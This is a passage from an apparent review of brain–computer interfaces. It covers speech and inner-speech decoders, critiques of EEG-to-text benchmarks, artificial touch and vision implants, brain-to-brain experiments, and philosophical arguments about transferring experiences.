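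3. Decode the sounds. A neural network converts these features into probabilities for phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another, such as the "b" in "bat" and the "p" in "pat".
4. Apply a language prior. A language model looks for the words that best fit both the phoneme probabilities and its knowledge of which word sequences are likely.

The last step follows Bayes' rule:

P(words | signal) ∝ P(signal | words) × P(words)

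P(signal | words) describes how well the brain signal fits a sentence, and P(words) is the language prior. Suppose a user tries to say "I can't eat nuts", and the signal is twice as likely under "can't" as under "can". If "I can eat nuts" is five times as likely under the language prior, multiplying the two probabilities makes the wrong sentence win by 2.5 to 1. With a clearer recording that favoured "can't" by 20 to 1, the right sentence would win by 4 to 1. A language prior therefore corrects many errors when the signal is good but introduces some when it is poor. Yang and colleagues identify names, negations and unusual expressions as the cases where a user most needs the decoder to keep an unlikely choice.

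### Recording methods

No method records the whole brain in fine detail at high speed. The figures below are for particular devices in Yang and colleagues' survey, and other devices may do better or worse.

| Method | What it measures | Coverage | Detail | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microelectrodes in the brain | Firing of nearby neurons | A few small patches | Down to single neurons | Thousandths of a second |
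| Electrodes on the brain's surface | Combined electrical activity of nearby neurons | The area under the electrodes | 1.33 mm between contacts | Thousandths of a second |
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Voltages on the scalp | Whole scalp | Blurred | Thousandths of a second |
| Magnetoencephalography (MEG) | Magnetic fields outside the head | Whole head | Blurred | Thousandths of a second |
| Functional MRI (fMRI) | Blood oxygen | Whole brain | 2.6 mm | One image every 2 seconds |
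| Functional ultrasound | Blood volume | The area the probe can see | 0.3 mm | About 4 images a second |

The speeds for fMRI and ultrasound overstate how quickly these methods can track neural activity, because blood takes several seconds to respond however often the device takes an image.

Microelectrodes suit speech because the commands for the mouth come from a small area of the brain, but when people listen to stories, fMRI shows activity related to meaning across large areas on both sides. Individual neurons can also respond to what a word means in its sentence, so an implant could pick up some meaning, but it would miss activity elsewhere. The company Aleph, which is developing a rival method, estimates in *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) that even 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001 per cent of the brain.

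### Speech implants

Researchers usually score speech decoders by their word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words, and N the number of words in the correct text. The rate can exceed 100 per cent if the decoder adds enough extra words.

In 2023, a woman with ALS reached 62 words a minute using a decoder with a 125,000-word vocabulary, but it got 23.8 per cent of the words wrong. A year later, *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, by Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, reported far fewer errors. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the brain of a man in his 40s who also had ALS. On the first day, after 30 minutes of training data, the word error rate was 0.44 per cent with a 50-word vocabulary. On the second day, after another 1.4 hours of data, it was 9.8 per cent with 125,000 words.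 With more training it fell to 2.5 per cent, and was still there more than eight months after surgery.

The same man then used the system at home, where he averaged 56 words a minute. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 3,800 hours of use, including idle time, with no researcher present. His carers needed about 20 minutes a day to set up the equipment, and he could then use it for up to 19 hours. He communicated 183,060 sentences, wrote emails and kept a full-time job.

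When he copied sentences from a screen, the decoder got more than 99 per cent of the words right. At home, it got only 53.3 per cent of sentences completely right at the first attempt. He corrected another 12.9 per cent and rated 26.1 per cent as mostly correct. Much of this gap comes from how he spoke. The score above 99 per cent came from tests in which he used his voice, at about 31 words a minute. At home he switched to silently mouthing the words, which was faster and less tiring, but accuracy in tests of silent speech was 96.5 per cent. His sentences averaged about 11 words. If errors were independent, a decoder with 99 per cent word accuracy would get 90 per cent of 11-word sentences completely right, and one with 96.5 per cent would get 68 per cent. He also judged strictly, counting "cats" for "cat" as a mistake. Results improved in later months, but his highest speed and highest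 accuracy came from different tests.

Some of the decoder's errors are hard to spot. The participant rated the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as only mostly correct, but it is grammatical, and a reader can't tell which part is wrong. Yang and colleagues also report that the system occasionally produced nonsense when he was supposed to be asleep.

Neuralink is recruiting for its own speech trial. According to TrialX's *VOICE*, the trial is open to people aged 22 to 75, and the implant is for adults with both severe, irreversible speech impairment and limited use of their arms.

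These implants are a major advance for people who can't speak, but what they carry is still language. Some newer systems also carry a little of the non-linguistic tone and gesture that normally accompany speech. One turns the man's brain activity directly into a synthetic voice, which lets him stress a word or produce a melody. Listeners who wrote down what they heard got a median of 44 per cent of the words wrong, though they did well when choosing from six possible sentences. In another, which Brosler and colleagues published in 2026, a participant tried to say a phrase while imagining a gesture. The decoder identified 70 per cent of the phrases and 66 per cent of the gestures, with ten of each to choose from, and an animated figure performed the gesture. Choosing from ten gestures is closer to giving commands than to expressing oneself freely.

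### Inner speech

Trying to speak with a paralysed mouth is tiring, so some users would rather say the words silently in their heads. They would also want a decoder to ignore inner speech they mean to keep private. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether a decoder could meet both needs in four people with electrodes in the brain's speech-movement area. Three had severely impaired speech, and the fourth could move only his eyes. One of the four was the man from the home study.

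The researchers began with seven short words, which participants tried to say, imagined saying, heard or read. Random guessing would be right 14.3 per cent of the time. For one participant, a decoder identified imagined words with 72.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 97.9 per cent for attempted speech. For another, accuracy was higher for words she heard (92.1 per cent) than for words she tried to say (80 per cent). Each word produced a similar pattern of brain activity across the tasks, but it was generally weaker when the person wasn't trying to speak.

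Three participants then imagined saying whole sentences from a prompt while a decoder displayed the words in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, the word error rates were 14, 24 and 33 per cent. Two also tried the 125,000-word vocabulary, with error rates of 26 and 54 per cent. The participants preferred inner speech because it took less effort and was less conspicuous.

To test whether a decoder could pick up inner speech that nobody had asked for, Kunz and colleagues gave one participant a memory task. She saw three arrows, such as up, right, up, remembered them, and then moved a joystick in those directions. People often remember such a sequence by repeating the words to themselves. A decoder could identify all three directions above chance from activity in her speech area. It couldn't identify directions above chance when she had only one arrow to remember, or when she saw the movements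 as a line drawing to copy. The signal was stronger when the researchers asked her to remember the arrows in words than when they asked her to remember them as a picture. A second participant showed a weaker effect, and only while she was making the movements.

Two participants also counted coloured shapes on a screen, again with no instruction to use inner speech. The decoded numbers tended to rise during each count. The researchers had restricted the language model to number words and made it treat each one independently, so it couldn't have supplied the rising order. Decoding was much less successful when people thought about open-ended prompts such as a favourite film quote. The output contained more words than when they tried to clear their minds, but most of it was gibberish, and the decoder never recovered complete, intelligible sentences.

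The results are strong evidence that an implant can detect some private inner speech, particularly when someone is rehearsing or counting in words, but they don't show that it can follow a train of thought. A decoder trained only on attempted speech performed above chance on inner speech, so leaving inner speech out of the training data isn't enough to keep it from being decoded.

Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. The first uses a difference in overall activity between trying to speak and only imagining it, which they call the "motor-intent" dimension. They trained a decoder on both kinds of speech, with the inner speech labelled as silence. It then ignored inner speech while decoding attempted speech about as well as before. They tested this only on recordings, not during live use.

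The other safeguard is for people who want to communicate by inner speech. The system stays locked until the user silently says a keyword. In live tests with one participant, it correctly judged whether the keyword was present 98.75 per cent of the time. If the system misses the keyword, the user has to say it again, but a false detection could put a private thought on the screen. The combined figure doesn't show how often each mistake would happen over a day of ordinary thinking. The keyword also protects users only from accidental disclosure, because whoever controls the software could remove it, so privacy depends on law as well as engineering.

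### Decoding the gist

Some decoders are designed to recover the meaning of a passage rather than its speech sounds. Jerry Tang and colleagues (2023) used fMRI to reconstruct stories that three people had heard. A scanner that takes an image every 2 seconds collects only one for about every five spoken words, and the slow blood response blurs neighbouring images together, so words cannot be recovered individually.

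The decoder built by Tang and colleagues uses a language model to generate several possible continuations of the text. A second model, trained on the listener's earlier scans, estimates how well the recorded brain activity fits someone hearing each one. The decoder keeps the best candidates, extends them and repeats the process. The resulting text can convey the right gist in completely different words. Word error rate is a harsh test of such a system because it counts paraphrases as errors. In a later comparison, Tang's decoder had a word error rate of 97 per cent, and the best newer system had 95 per cent. In a fairer test, people were given only the decoded text and answered questions about the original story.

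The decoder also worked to some extent when participants imagined telling one-minute stories or watched silent films. The imagined stories came from a set of five, and the researchers compared the decoder's output with what participants said when they later told the stories aloud. Decoding these stories is better evidence than decoding isolated words, but it is still far from decoding whatever someone chooses to think. Yang and colleagues note that decoding also depended on the participant's cooperation.

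The silent films are the most interesting case here because the input had no words. Tomoyasu Horikawa's "mind captioning" (2025) took this further, using fMRI to predict numerical features of the meaning of a video's caption, then repeatedly editing a sentence until its features matched. The method produced descriptions of videos people were watching or remembering. It still worked without data from the brain's main language areas, which makes it less likely that the decoder was simply picking up silent narration. However, the participants were viewing or recalling clips the researchers had chosen rather than composing messages.

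Researchers have also tried MEG, which is much faster than fMRI. In one experiment, a decoder picked out the three-second piece of speech a person was hearing from more than 1,000 options up to 41 per cent of the time. That is impressive for a device outside the head, but the options always included the right answer. Writing a sentence from scratch is much harder. Landau and colleagues (2026) built a MEG decoder that predicts the overall meaning of a sentence and then turns it into words. Its output scored 83.0 out of 100 for similarity to the real sentences, but random noise scored 81.9. The word error rate was 192.5 per cent, partly because the decoder's sentences were too long.

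### Fluent text from noise

Noise can score 81.9 because a language model can write plausible sentences without any brain data. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested how far this explained published EEG results. They used recordings from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles, and trained each model twice, once on the EEG and once on random numbers.

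They also tested the effect of teacher forcing, in which the model receives the correct previous words each time it predicts the next one. If the model predicts "dog" when the text says "cat", it still receives "cat" before predicting the next word. This is a common way to train a language model, but in a test it reveals much of the correct text, which a decoder would not have in real use.

With a language model called BART, the scores for word overlap were:

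| Input in training and testing | With teacher forcing | Without teacher forcing |
|---|---|---|
| EEG | 39.3% | 13.7% |
| Random numbers | 39.7% | 14.2% |

Teacher forcing nearly tripled the score, but the EEG made no useful difference. Across three language models and two sets of reading tasks, noise scored higher than EEG in 8 of 12 comparisons, and EEG never led by more than 1.5 points. For a review of a mediocre film, the model trained and tested on EEG produced "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946" when it had no correct words to follow. The model trained on noise produced a sentence about a man's political science degree from the University of Virginia.

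Yiqun Duan, one of the co-authors, had earlier led work on DeWave, an EEG decoder whose published scores also relied on teacher forcing. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) concludes that several prominent systems can't generate useful text without teacher forcing.

Decoders can also use other shortcuts. Some researchers tested decoders on new people but used sentences from the training data. When others removed the repeated sentences, one system's word-overlap score fell from 58.1 to 18.5. In a MEG test, the input format revealed the length of each sentence. Given only noise in that format, the decoder identified the next word or part of a word 66.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.6 per cent for real recordings. When all inputs were the same length, the scores fell to 1.5 per cent for noise and 5.1 per cent for real recordings. Guessing would have scored 0.05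 per cent, so the real recordings still contained some information, but much less than the original score suggested.

At least one EEG result has held up under stricter testing. Wang and colleagues' SemKey (2026) generated text without teacher forcing for sentences that were absent from its training data. A program then matched each output to the right sentence out of 24 in 16.2 per cent of cases, compared with 4.2 per cent expected by chance. An older decoder's output shared more words with the correct sentences but scored exactly at chance on this test. SemKey therefore seems to recover a little meaning, though it would be useless for conversation.

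A decoder can rely on a strong language prior as long as its output still depends on the brain. When Tang and colleagues replaced the scores from the brain scans with random ones, their decoder performed no better than chance. When they erased the preceding text instead, it did worse briefly and then recovered. The man with the home speech implant can check the output even more simply, because he knows what he was trying to say.

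A decoder may fail on random noise, however, merely because the noise looks nothing like its training data. Swapping real recordings between sentences is often a better test, because the input still looks like brain activity but no longer matches the text. If the output is just as good after the swap, the decoder did not get the words from the recordings.

### Testing for meaning without words

Even a decoder that passes these tests might be reading silent speech. The river test described by Yang and colleagues is meant to address this problem by interfering with inner speech while a person privately decides whether a boat should pass. One way to interfere is articulatory suppression, in which the person keeps repeating an irrelevant word or sound.

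Interpreting the result requires the comparison task, which is equally difficult but non-verbal. If accuracy falls only when the participant has to repeat the sound, the decoder probably relied on inner speech. If it falls equally in both conditions, the participant may have been distracted. To check that the interference worked, the researchers would run separate trials in which people compose sentences and a second decoder tries to recover the wording. Testing new goals would help rule out a program that has learned only to separate "pass" from "stop".

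Even if accuracy didn't drop in either condition, the test couldn't rule out silent speech. Repeating a sound occupies the machinery for pronouncing words, but a person might think of a word without pronouncing it, or fit one in between repetitions. The check with whole sentences doesn't rule this out either, because choosing between two options takes only a single word. A decision that involved several conditions would be harder to put into silent speech this way.

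In the arrow experiment by Kunz and colleagues, the participant planned movements from a line drawing, so her brain presumably held information about the directions, but the electrodes in her speech area didn't reveal it. Better decoding of that area may therefore improve speech implants without bringing wordless communication any closer. A device for wordless meaning would probably need to record from other areas too.

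For many users, the distinction wouldn't matter. Someone who wants the boat to stop gets the same benefit whether or not the word "stop" crossed their mind. The distinction does matter for the more ambitious claim that a neural interface will let people convey things they can't put into words.

### Decoding without surgery

Healthy people are unlikely to have brain surgery just to send messages to an AI system, so wider use of read channels depends on non-surgical devices. EEG is the easiest to wear, but its results with inner speech have been unreliable. When Tates and colleagues (2026) repeated published methods on several datasets, decoding was statistically significant for an average of only 36 per cent of participants, and accuracy was 2 to 39 percentage points lower than originally reported. MEG and fMRI give better results under controlled conditions, but an fMRI scanner can't be worn.

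Ultrasound might eventually provide some of fMRI's coverage in a portable device. A probe sends sound pulses into the head and detects echoes from moving red blood cells. Active neurons receive more blood, so changes in the echoes show roughly where activity has increased. The skull is the main obstacle. Researchers have decoded finger movements with ultrasound, but only in people with a section of skull that lets the sound through. Through intact skulls, one study detected changes in blood flow when its 13 participants held their breath. This is far from decoding language, and Yang and colleagues found no human study that had decoded words with ultrasound, through an intact skull or otherwise.

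In June 2026, Aleph published a detailed three-dimensional image of blood vessels in a living person's brain, taken through the skull. The method depends on tiny gas bubbles infused into the blood during a four-minute scan. The company wants to stop using bubbles, but red blood cells reflect much less sound than the bubbles do, and the technique that gave the image its fine detail works only with bubbles. The image shows where the vessels are, which is useful groundwork, but the company hasn't used it to decode anything.

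Merge Labs is the best-known company pursuing a non-surgical approach for general use. Its co-founders include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and three brain-interface researchers, Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announces a stake in the company and promises much higher bandwidth through "biology, devices, and AI", but doesn't describe a device or report any results. *‘The pieces are finally in place’: Bridge Neurotech raises $13.5M* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Merge Labs is building an ultrasound interface. Bridge, a competitor, plans an ultrasound wearable and was enrolling volunteers for its first human study in October 2026. The study accepts healthy adults and people with certain skull implants, which should help show how much of the signal an intact skull removes.

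OpenAI expects AI to interpret what users intend and to "operate reliably with limited and noisy signals". Better software will probably extract more from a weak recording. But a model with enough data about a user could also guess many requests from the time of day and the user's last few messages, and its correct guesses would look like successful brain reading. Merge Labs could measure how much the recordings contribute by giving the same model recordings from the wrong moments and checking how often it still produced the right request.

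## Sending content into the brain

Sending content into the brain requires producing the right activity in the right cells, whereas reading content out can work from a small, noisy sample of brain activity. With enough examples, a decoder can learn which patterns go with which words. Implants can decode with few errors the words a person is trying to say, but Yang and colleagues report that stimulating the brain through implants does not yet consistently make people hear anything like speech. So far, stimulation has mostly made people feel touches on the hand and see points of light.

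### Why writing is harder than reading

Intracortical microstimulation sends tiny pulses of current through electrodes in the brain's outer layer. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Intracortical Microstimulation in Brain–Computer Interfaces*, give an early rule for how far a pulse reaches:

I = kr²

I is the current, r is the distance at which it can still activate cells, and k is a constant. Doubling the current multiplies r by √2, or about 1.4, so the affected volume nearly triples. A stronger sensation is therefore usually less precise.

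This rule is too simple because it treats the affected region as a ball. Current also excites passing axons, the long fibres that carry signals between neurons, and these may belong to cells some distance away. Two neighbouring electrodes can therefore activate many of the same cells. *Linking spatially distributed neuronal activation overlap to the limits of perceptual discrimination* (2026) investigates how much this overlap limits an animal's ability to tell two electrodes apart.

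Adding electrodes helps, but each one displaces tissue. Silicon is millions of times stiffer than the brain, so small movements injure the tissue around an implant. Scar tissue can then cut the electrodes off from nearby neurons. Hu and colleagues warn that stronger or longer stimulation may also kill neurons. Even safe stimulation can stop working for a while, since an artificial sensation of touch may fade in less than a minute if the current stays on.

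Researchers also have to know which cells to stimulate to produce a particular sensation or thought. The brain areas that first process sight and touch contain maps, in which neighbouring patches of tissue correspond to neighbouring points in the visual field or on the skin. The layout of these maps and the position of the implant vary from person to person, so researchers stimulate through each electrode and ask what the person sees or feels. Nobody has a map showing which cells to stimulate to make someone think of an opening bridge. The right pattern of stimulation probably also depends on what that person associates with bridges.

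### Using the senses instead

A screen or loudspeaker avoids these problems because the eyes and ears already connect to the right cells, and people have spent their whole lives learning to interpret the signals. The designer of a screen doesn't need to know anything about the viewer's neurons. For someone who can see and hear, a write channel is worth having only if it delivers something that pictures and sounds can't.

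In sensory substitution, one sense takes over part of the work of a missing one, which is often possible. In the 1960s, Paul Bach-y-Rita's team built a chair with 400 vibrating points that reproduced a camera's image on a blind person's back. A later system called The vOICe turns images into sound by scanning them from left to right, using pitch for height and loudness for brightness. These devices give a coarse picture and take a lot of practice, but they don't require surgery.

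Brain stimulation doesn't have to imitate natural activity to be useful, because animals can learn a new code. In one experiment that Hu and colleagues describe, six rats received stimulation in the brain's touch area at a frequency that depended on the signal from an infrared sensor. They learned to use infrared light, which they couldn't otherwise see, to find water, and could still distinguish the stimulation from a touch on their whiskers.

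However, the animals learned these codes through many rewarded trials in a particular task. In another experiment, a monkey learned to use stimulation of its touch area as a cue, but not stimulation of the posterior parietal cortex, a later stage of the brain's processing. Hu and colleagues suggest that the method may depend on producing sensations the animal can tell apart. If so, the method is more like tapping Morse code on someone's arm than giving them an idea.

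### Artificial touch

In *Conveying tactile object characteristics through customized intracortical microstimulation*, Verbaarschot, Karapetyan and colleagues (2025) let three paralysed men design their own sensations. Only about seven people in the world had suitable implants at the time. Each man touched a picture of a cat, an apple, a towel, a piece of toast or a key with his left hand, which he could still move a little. Three implanted electrodes then produced a sensation that moved across his right hand. He adjusted four settings, including the strength and frequency of the pulses, without knowing which control did what.

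The men described the sensations vividly, and one said a sensation was "just like petting a cat". The researchers then replayed the sensations without the pictures and asked the men which object each one belonged to. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

| Participant | Median satisfaction with own sensations | Correct at the end of a session | Correct 3 to 17 weeks after the main sessions |
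|---|---|---|---|
| P2 | 68% | 36% | 22% |
| P3 | 85% | 22% | 19% |
| C1 | 91% | 37% | 25% |

P2 and C1 did better than chance at first, but nobody did in the later test. P3 was more satisfied with his sensations than P2 was, but he could hardly recognise them and had spent much less time trying out the settings. When he could see a picture, his ratings shifted towards how the object ought to feel, so some of the vividness probably came from the picture.

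Wolpaw's formula gives about 0.11 bits per touch for 37 per cent accuracy with five options, out of a possible 2.3. This figure is somewhat too low, because the formula treats near misses, such as mistaking a cat for a towel, like any other error. P2 chose an object of the correct softness or hardness 66 per cent of the time and C1 did so 81 per cent of the time, so the touches conveyed at least one broad quality.

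Other researchers have made artificial touch feel more natural by copying the timing of real touch. Nerves in the skin fire rapidly when contact begins and then slow down. Hobbs, Greenspon and colleagues (2025), in *Biomimetic stimulation patterns drive natural artificial touch percepts using intracortical microstimulation*, imitated this burst in three people. According to Hu and colleagues, patterns of this kind feel more natural and let people detect smaller differences in pressure. *Tactile edges and motion via patterned microstimulation of the human somatosensory cortex* (2025) describes how combining electrodes can produce the feeling of an edge, or of something moving across the skin, rather than a single point. According to UChicago Medicine's *Fine-tuned brain-computer interface makes prosthetic limbs feel more real*, this method uses the overlap between neighbouring electrodes.

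This work is meant to give feeling to prosthetic hands, and even simple sensations make it worthwhile. Someone who can feel a robotic hand make contact doesn't have to watch it all the time. Touch feedback has already improved one participant's control of a brain-operated device.

### Points of light

Stimulating the visual cortex produces phosphenes, which are spots or flashes seen without any light entering the eye. *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* (2026) describes a 57-year-old woman, blind for 16 years, who had an implant called CORTIVIS for six months. She saw phosphenes from 88 of its 96 electrodes. After training she could recognise letters including I, L, C, V and O, and she located objects with 100 per cent accuracy. The programme of a neurotechnology congress, The Brain and The Chip (2026), reports experience with five CORTIVIS volunteers since 2018.

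A wireless implant developed in Chicago uses more electrodes. *The Role of Scalp EEG Recordings During Cortical Visual Prosthesis Testing* gives 400 for the first recipient and 512 for the second. The third received 544 in May 2026, according to Illinois Tech's *Third Successful Implantation of Wireless Visual Prosthesis Brain Implant* (2026). If every electrode produced a separate dot, 544 of them would make a picture of about 23 by 23 dots. The team compares the resulting vision to looking through the holes of a colander, according to Laws's *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see* (2026). The implant doesn't let people recognise faces or do without a cane. Illinois Tech says it helps participants find their way around and carry out simple visual tasks, but gives no scores.

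Users may have to learn what their phosphenes mean. *Neural Vision Restoration in Ophthalmology* (2026) cites a study in which people with retinal implants gradually built up a "lexicon of flashes" using touch, hearing and memory. Brain implants can avoid some of this learning by using the visual map. In an experiment described by Hu and colleagues, monkeys that had learned to recognise letters by eye could then recognise them as patterns of phosphenes.

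*The unexpected sight* (2026) describes a participant in an implant trial who had been completely blind for more than three years. After stimulation began, he regained enough natural vision to read large letters. Researchers testing these implants therefore need to check whether a participant is seeing through the implant or through their own eyes.

No patient has yet received Blindsight, Neuralink's visual implant. Musk announced in December 2026 that the first implantation was near, according to Delgado (2026) in *Neuralink se acerca a uno de los mayores sueños de Elon Musk*. Devices that work through the eye are further along. The neurotechnology company Science Corporation can now sell one in Europe, according to Landymore (2026) in *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale*.

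### From one brain to another

The brain-to-brain experiments pass one person's decoded signal to another through a coil held against the receiver's head. The coil's magnetic pulses produce currents in the brain tissue below. In *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans*, Rao, Stocco and colleagues (2014) aimed the coil at the area that controls movement. When the sender imagined moving a hand, the receiver's hand moved without the receiver having to understand anything.

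Grau, Ginhoux and colleagues (2014), in *Conscious Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans Using Non-Invasive Technologies*, wanted the receiver to be aware of the message. On 28 March 2014, they sent the word "hola" from a person in India to a person in France:

1. The researchers turned the word into 20 bits, using a code with five bits for each letter. They made seven copies and scrambled the resulting 140 bits.
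2. A screen showed the sender one bit at a time. He imagined moving his hands for a 1 and his feet for a 0, while EEG recorded his brain activity.
3. A computer decoded each bit and emailed it to France.
4. A robot held a coil over the receiver's visual cortex. In one orientation the coil produced a phosphene, which meant 1. Turned by 90 degrees, it produced none, which meant 0.
5. The receiver said aloud whether he had seen a flash.
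6. The bits were unscrambled, and the majority among the seven copies decided each one.

The team sent "ciao" to a second receiver ten days later. Both words arrived correctly, although 11 per cent of the bits were wrong in the first transmission and 4 per cent in the second. At an 11 per cent error rate, a single 20-bit copy would arrive intact only about 10 per cent of the time, while a majority vote among seven copies would succeed about 93 per cent of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

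Grau and colleagues tried to rule out ordinary sensation. In an earlier version, the robot moved the coil to a different place for each kind of bit, and the receiver might have felt or heard the difference. The researchers switched to rotating the coil on one spot, and gave the receivers earplugs and an eye mask. In tests without phosphenes, the receivers could barely tell the two orientations apart.

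This is good evidence that information passed from one brain to another, but the amount was very small. The 140 bits took 70 minutes to send, at 2 bits per minute. An expert typist conveys about 600 bits per minute.

*BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2018) connected people in groups of three. Five groups played a game like Tetris, in which the receiver had to decide whether to rotate a falling block but couldn't see the gap it had to fill. The two senders could see the gap. Each looked at one of two lights, flashing 17 times a second for "rotate" and 15 for "do not rotate", and a computer detected the choice from EEG. The receiver then got two magnetic pulses, eight seconds apart for safety. Seeing a flash of light (a phosphene) meant "rotate". The receiver answered using the same kind of flashing lights, and the senders could then correct a mistake.

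The groups got an average of 81 per cent of the blocks right, where guessing would give 50. The researchers also made one sender unreliable by reversing that person's messages in 10 of the 16 rounds. The receivers gradually learned to rely on the other sender, using only the flashes and the results of the game.

The reliable sender conveyed an average of 0.336 bits per decision. Signalling took about ten seconds for the senders and another ten for the receiver, with eight seconds between the pulses, so each decision took roughly half a minute. At that rate, the sender conveyed about 0.7 bits in a minute, an amount a typist conveys in less than a tenth of a second.

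The flashes got their meaning entirely from codes agreed beforehand in words. A phosphene meant 1 in the earlier experiment and "rotate" in BrainNet, where the receiver's screen also showed whose message each pulse carried. The scrambled bits in the earlier experiment would have meant nothing to the receiver without the cipher and the letter code. That experiment was a linguistic channel by the definition used for spellers, since the message arrived as letters.

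### Has anyone received a concept?

Yang and colleagues set a stricter test for their fifth level. The recipient must make a new judgement and a meaningful revision based on content sent directly to the brain and by no other route. Sham stimulation, which only imitates the procedure and delivers no content, must not produce the same result. The recipient must also succeed with content that wasn't part of the training, so that memorising a code isn't enough.

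BrainNet meets part of the first condition, because the receivers weighed two messages and made a decision. They could revise it only by changing a yes to a no, or the reverse. A sham comparison would be awkward, because a pulse too weak to cause a phosphene was itself the signal for "do not rotate". BrainNet clearly fails the last condition, because it could send only two possible messages and the receivers knew both in advance.

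Visual implants handle new content better. The CORTIVIS participant could locate an object without first learning a separate signal for every position, and the monkeys recognised letters they had learned only by sight. But the implants delivered only a position or a shape, so the person must already know anything more that a letter means.

The test also has a gap, because an implant could pass it by sending only a picture. Suppose a future implant drew an opening bridge in phosphenes, and the user recognised it and suggested waiting areas on both banks. With a suitable sham comparison and some untrained examples, this could pass, even though the user had interpreted the image just as they would interpret a picture on a screen. Stronger evidence that a concept had been delivered would come from someone who understood the proposal without seeing, hearing or feeling anything that could represent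 it. They might then have trouble telling it apart from an idea of their own.

The nearest thing to sending content into the brain is a rat experiment described in *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation* (2019). Researchers recorded activity from the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, while donor rats did a memory task. When they transmitted this activity to the brains of untrained rats, those rats' performance improved. The transmission may have transferred specific knowledge, but the improvement could also have come from a general boost to memory.

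### Routes to richer writing

The most direct way is to use more electrodes. *Advances in neuroprostheses* (2026) describes monkeys with 1,024 electrodes in the visual cortex. Sequences of phosphenes conveyed the direction of movement to them with 70 to 80 per cent accuracy. Jiang and colleagues suggest stimulating areas that handle more complex information, perhaps to deliver the meanings of words, but they haven't demonstrated this.

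Another route is to make neurons respond to light by giving them an extra gene. Light can then activate the altered cells without exciting every nearby fibre, which electric current tends to do. Neuralink and Science Corporation have both combined this with transplanted neurons. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes how researchers grow or prepare neurons outside the body and place them on the brain's surface, where they form connections with the cells below. A light source activates the transplanted neurons, which pass the signal on.

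The evidence so far comes from mice. In Neuralink's experiments, three of seven mice learned to use the signals, after an average of 21 days of training. According to the patent, the others failed because so few of the transplanted cells had taken up the light-sensitive gene. Science Corporation loaded about 90,000 neurons into a grid of tiny wells, and about half of the wells still contained labelled neurons three weeks later. Five of nine mice learned to report when the light had switched the cells on.

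Reporting whether a light is on requires only one bit of information, however many cells the light activates. Transplanted neurons may reduce the damage that electrodes cause, but they form their own connections as they grow, so researchers would still have to find out what each group of cells makes a person perceive. Science Corporation hopes to test a device in a person by early 2028. Unlike a mouse, that person could say whether different patterns of light felt different, and what they felt like.

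## Could an experience be transferred whole?

If a volunteer with transplanted neurons described what the light made them feel, the researchers would learn about the experience without having it. Experience transfer, as proposed, would pass on what an experience is like rather than a description of it. Discussions of the idea often fail to distinguish three things a channel might achieve.

Suppose Ana has a headache. She can inform Ben about it by telling him that it throbs behind her left eye. A device might replicate it by giving Ben a separate headache that feels just like hers. Or Ana and Ben might share it, so that there is only one headache and both of them have it.

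| Proposal | What it needs |
|---|---|
| An AI system explains one person's pain to another | Information only |
| A child feels what a parent felt at the same age | A similar experience |
| A pupil receives a grandmaster's sense of a chess position | A similar experience, and the ability to use it |
| One person perceives through a bridge to another's brain | One experience that two people have |
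| An AI system produces an experience nobody has had | A new experience, with no original to match |
| An AI system passes on its own experience | An AI system that has experiences, and a way to replicate or share them |

An experience can sometimes be partly replicated without a neural interface. Plurality describes the Park of Aging, a museum exhibit in Tokyo where visors blur visitors' sight, the audio lacks high pitches, and ankle weights make walking hard. Visitors feel some of what an old person feels, but they know the weights will come off in a few minutes.

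### What descriptions leave out

In *What is it like to be a bat?*, Nagel (1974) argues that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Bats find their way by sonar, which is unlike any human sense. A person can imagine hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in their mouth, but they learn from this only what it would be like for a person to behave like a bat.

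Nagel thought of a point of view as a type that similar creatures can adopt, not something private to one individual. People can therefore often understand each other's experiences, though this gets harder the more they differ. He suggested that blind people who detect objects by clicking their tongues might be able to imagine roughly what sonar is like. He also hoped for an "objective phenomenology" that would describe the structure of an experience to beings that could never have it, though he expected it to leave something out. In *Objective bat phenomenology*, Nagel later complained that a critic had misrepresented him as claiming that we can know nothing of what it is like to be a bat.

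Frank Jackson made a similar point about people in 1982 with his thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn something new. Jackson concluded that there is more to know than the physical facts, and therefore that physicalism, the view that everything is physical, must be false.

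The case for transfer uses Mary differently:

1. Even a complete description doesn't tell someone what an experience is like.
2. What an experience is like depends on brain activity, so the same activity produces the same experience.
3. Recreating a person's brain activity in someone else would therefore give them the experience that the description left out.

Step 2 doesn't require physicalism, because someone who thinks experiences are non-physical can still accept that they reliably accompany certain brain activity. But Mary only had to see a tomato to have the experience she lacked, so her story shows the value of having an experience and gives no particular reason to prefer a brain implant to ordinary sight.

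### What does Mary gain?

Lewis (1988), in *What Experience Teaches*, replied that Mary gains the ability to remember, imagine and recognise the experience of red, rather than knowledge of a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* describes an objection involving Martha, who is very good at picturing shades midway between ones she has seen. Once she is told that cherry red lies between burgundy and fire red, she has the ability to imagine it, but until she uses that ability she doesn't seem to know what cherry red is like.

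Another reply is that Mary becomes acquainted with red, as someone might meet a person they have read about. Most physicalists prefer to say that she learns an old fact in a new way. Suppose John is in Amsterdam but has forgotten that he is John and believes he is in Venice. He may still know that John is in Amsterdam. When he realises "I am in Amsterdam", he gains new knowledge of a fact he already knew.

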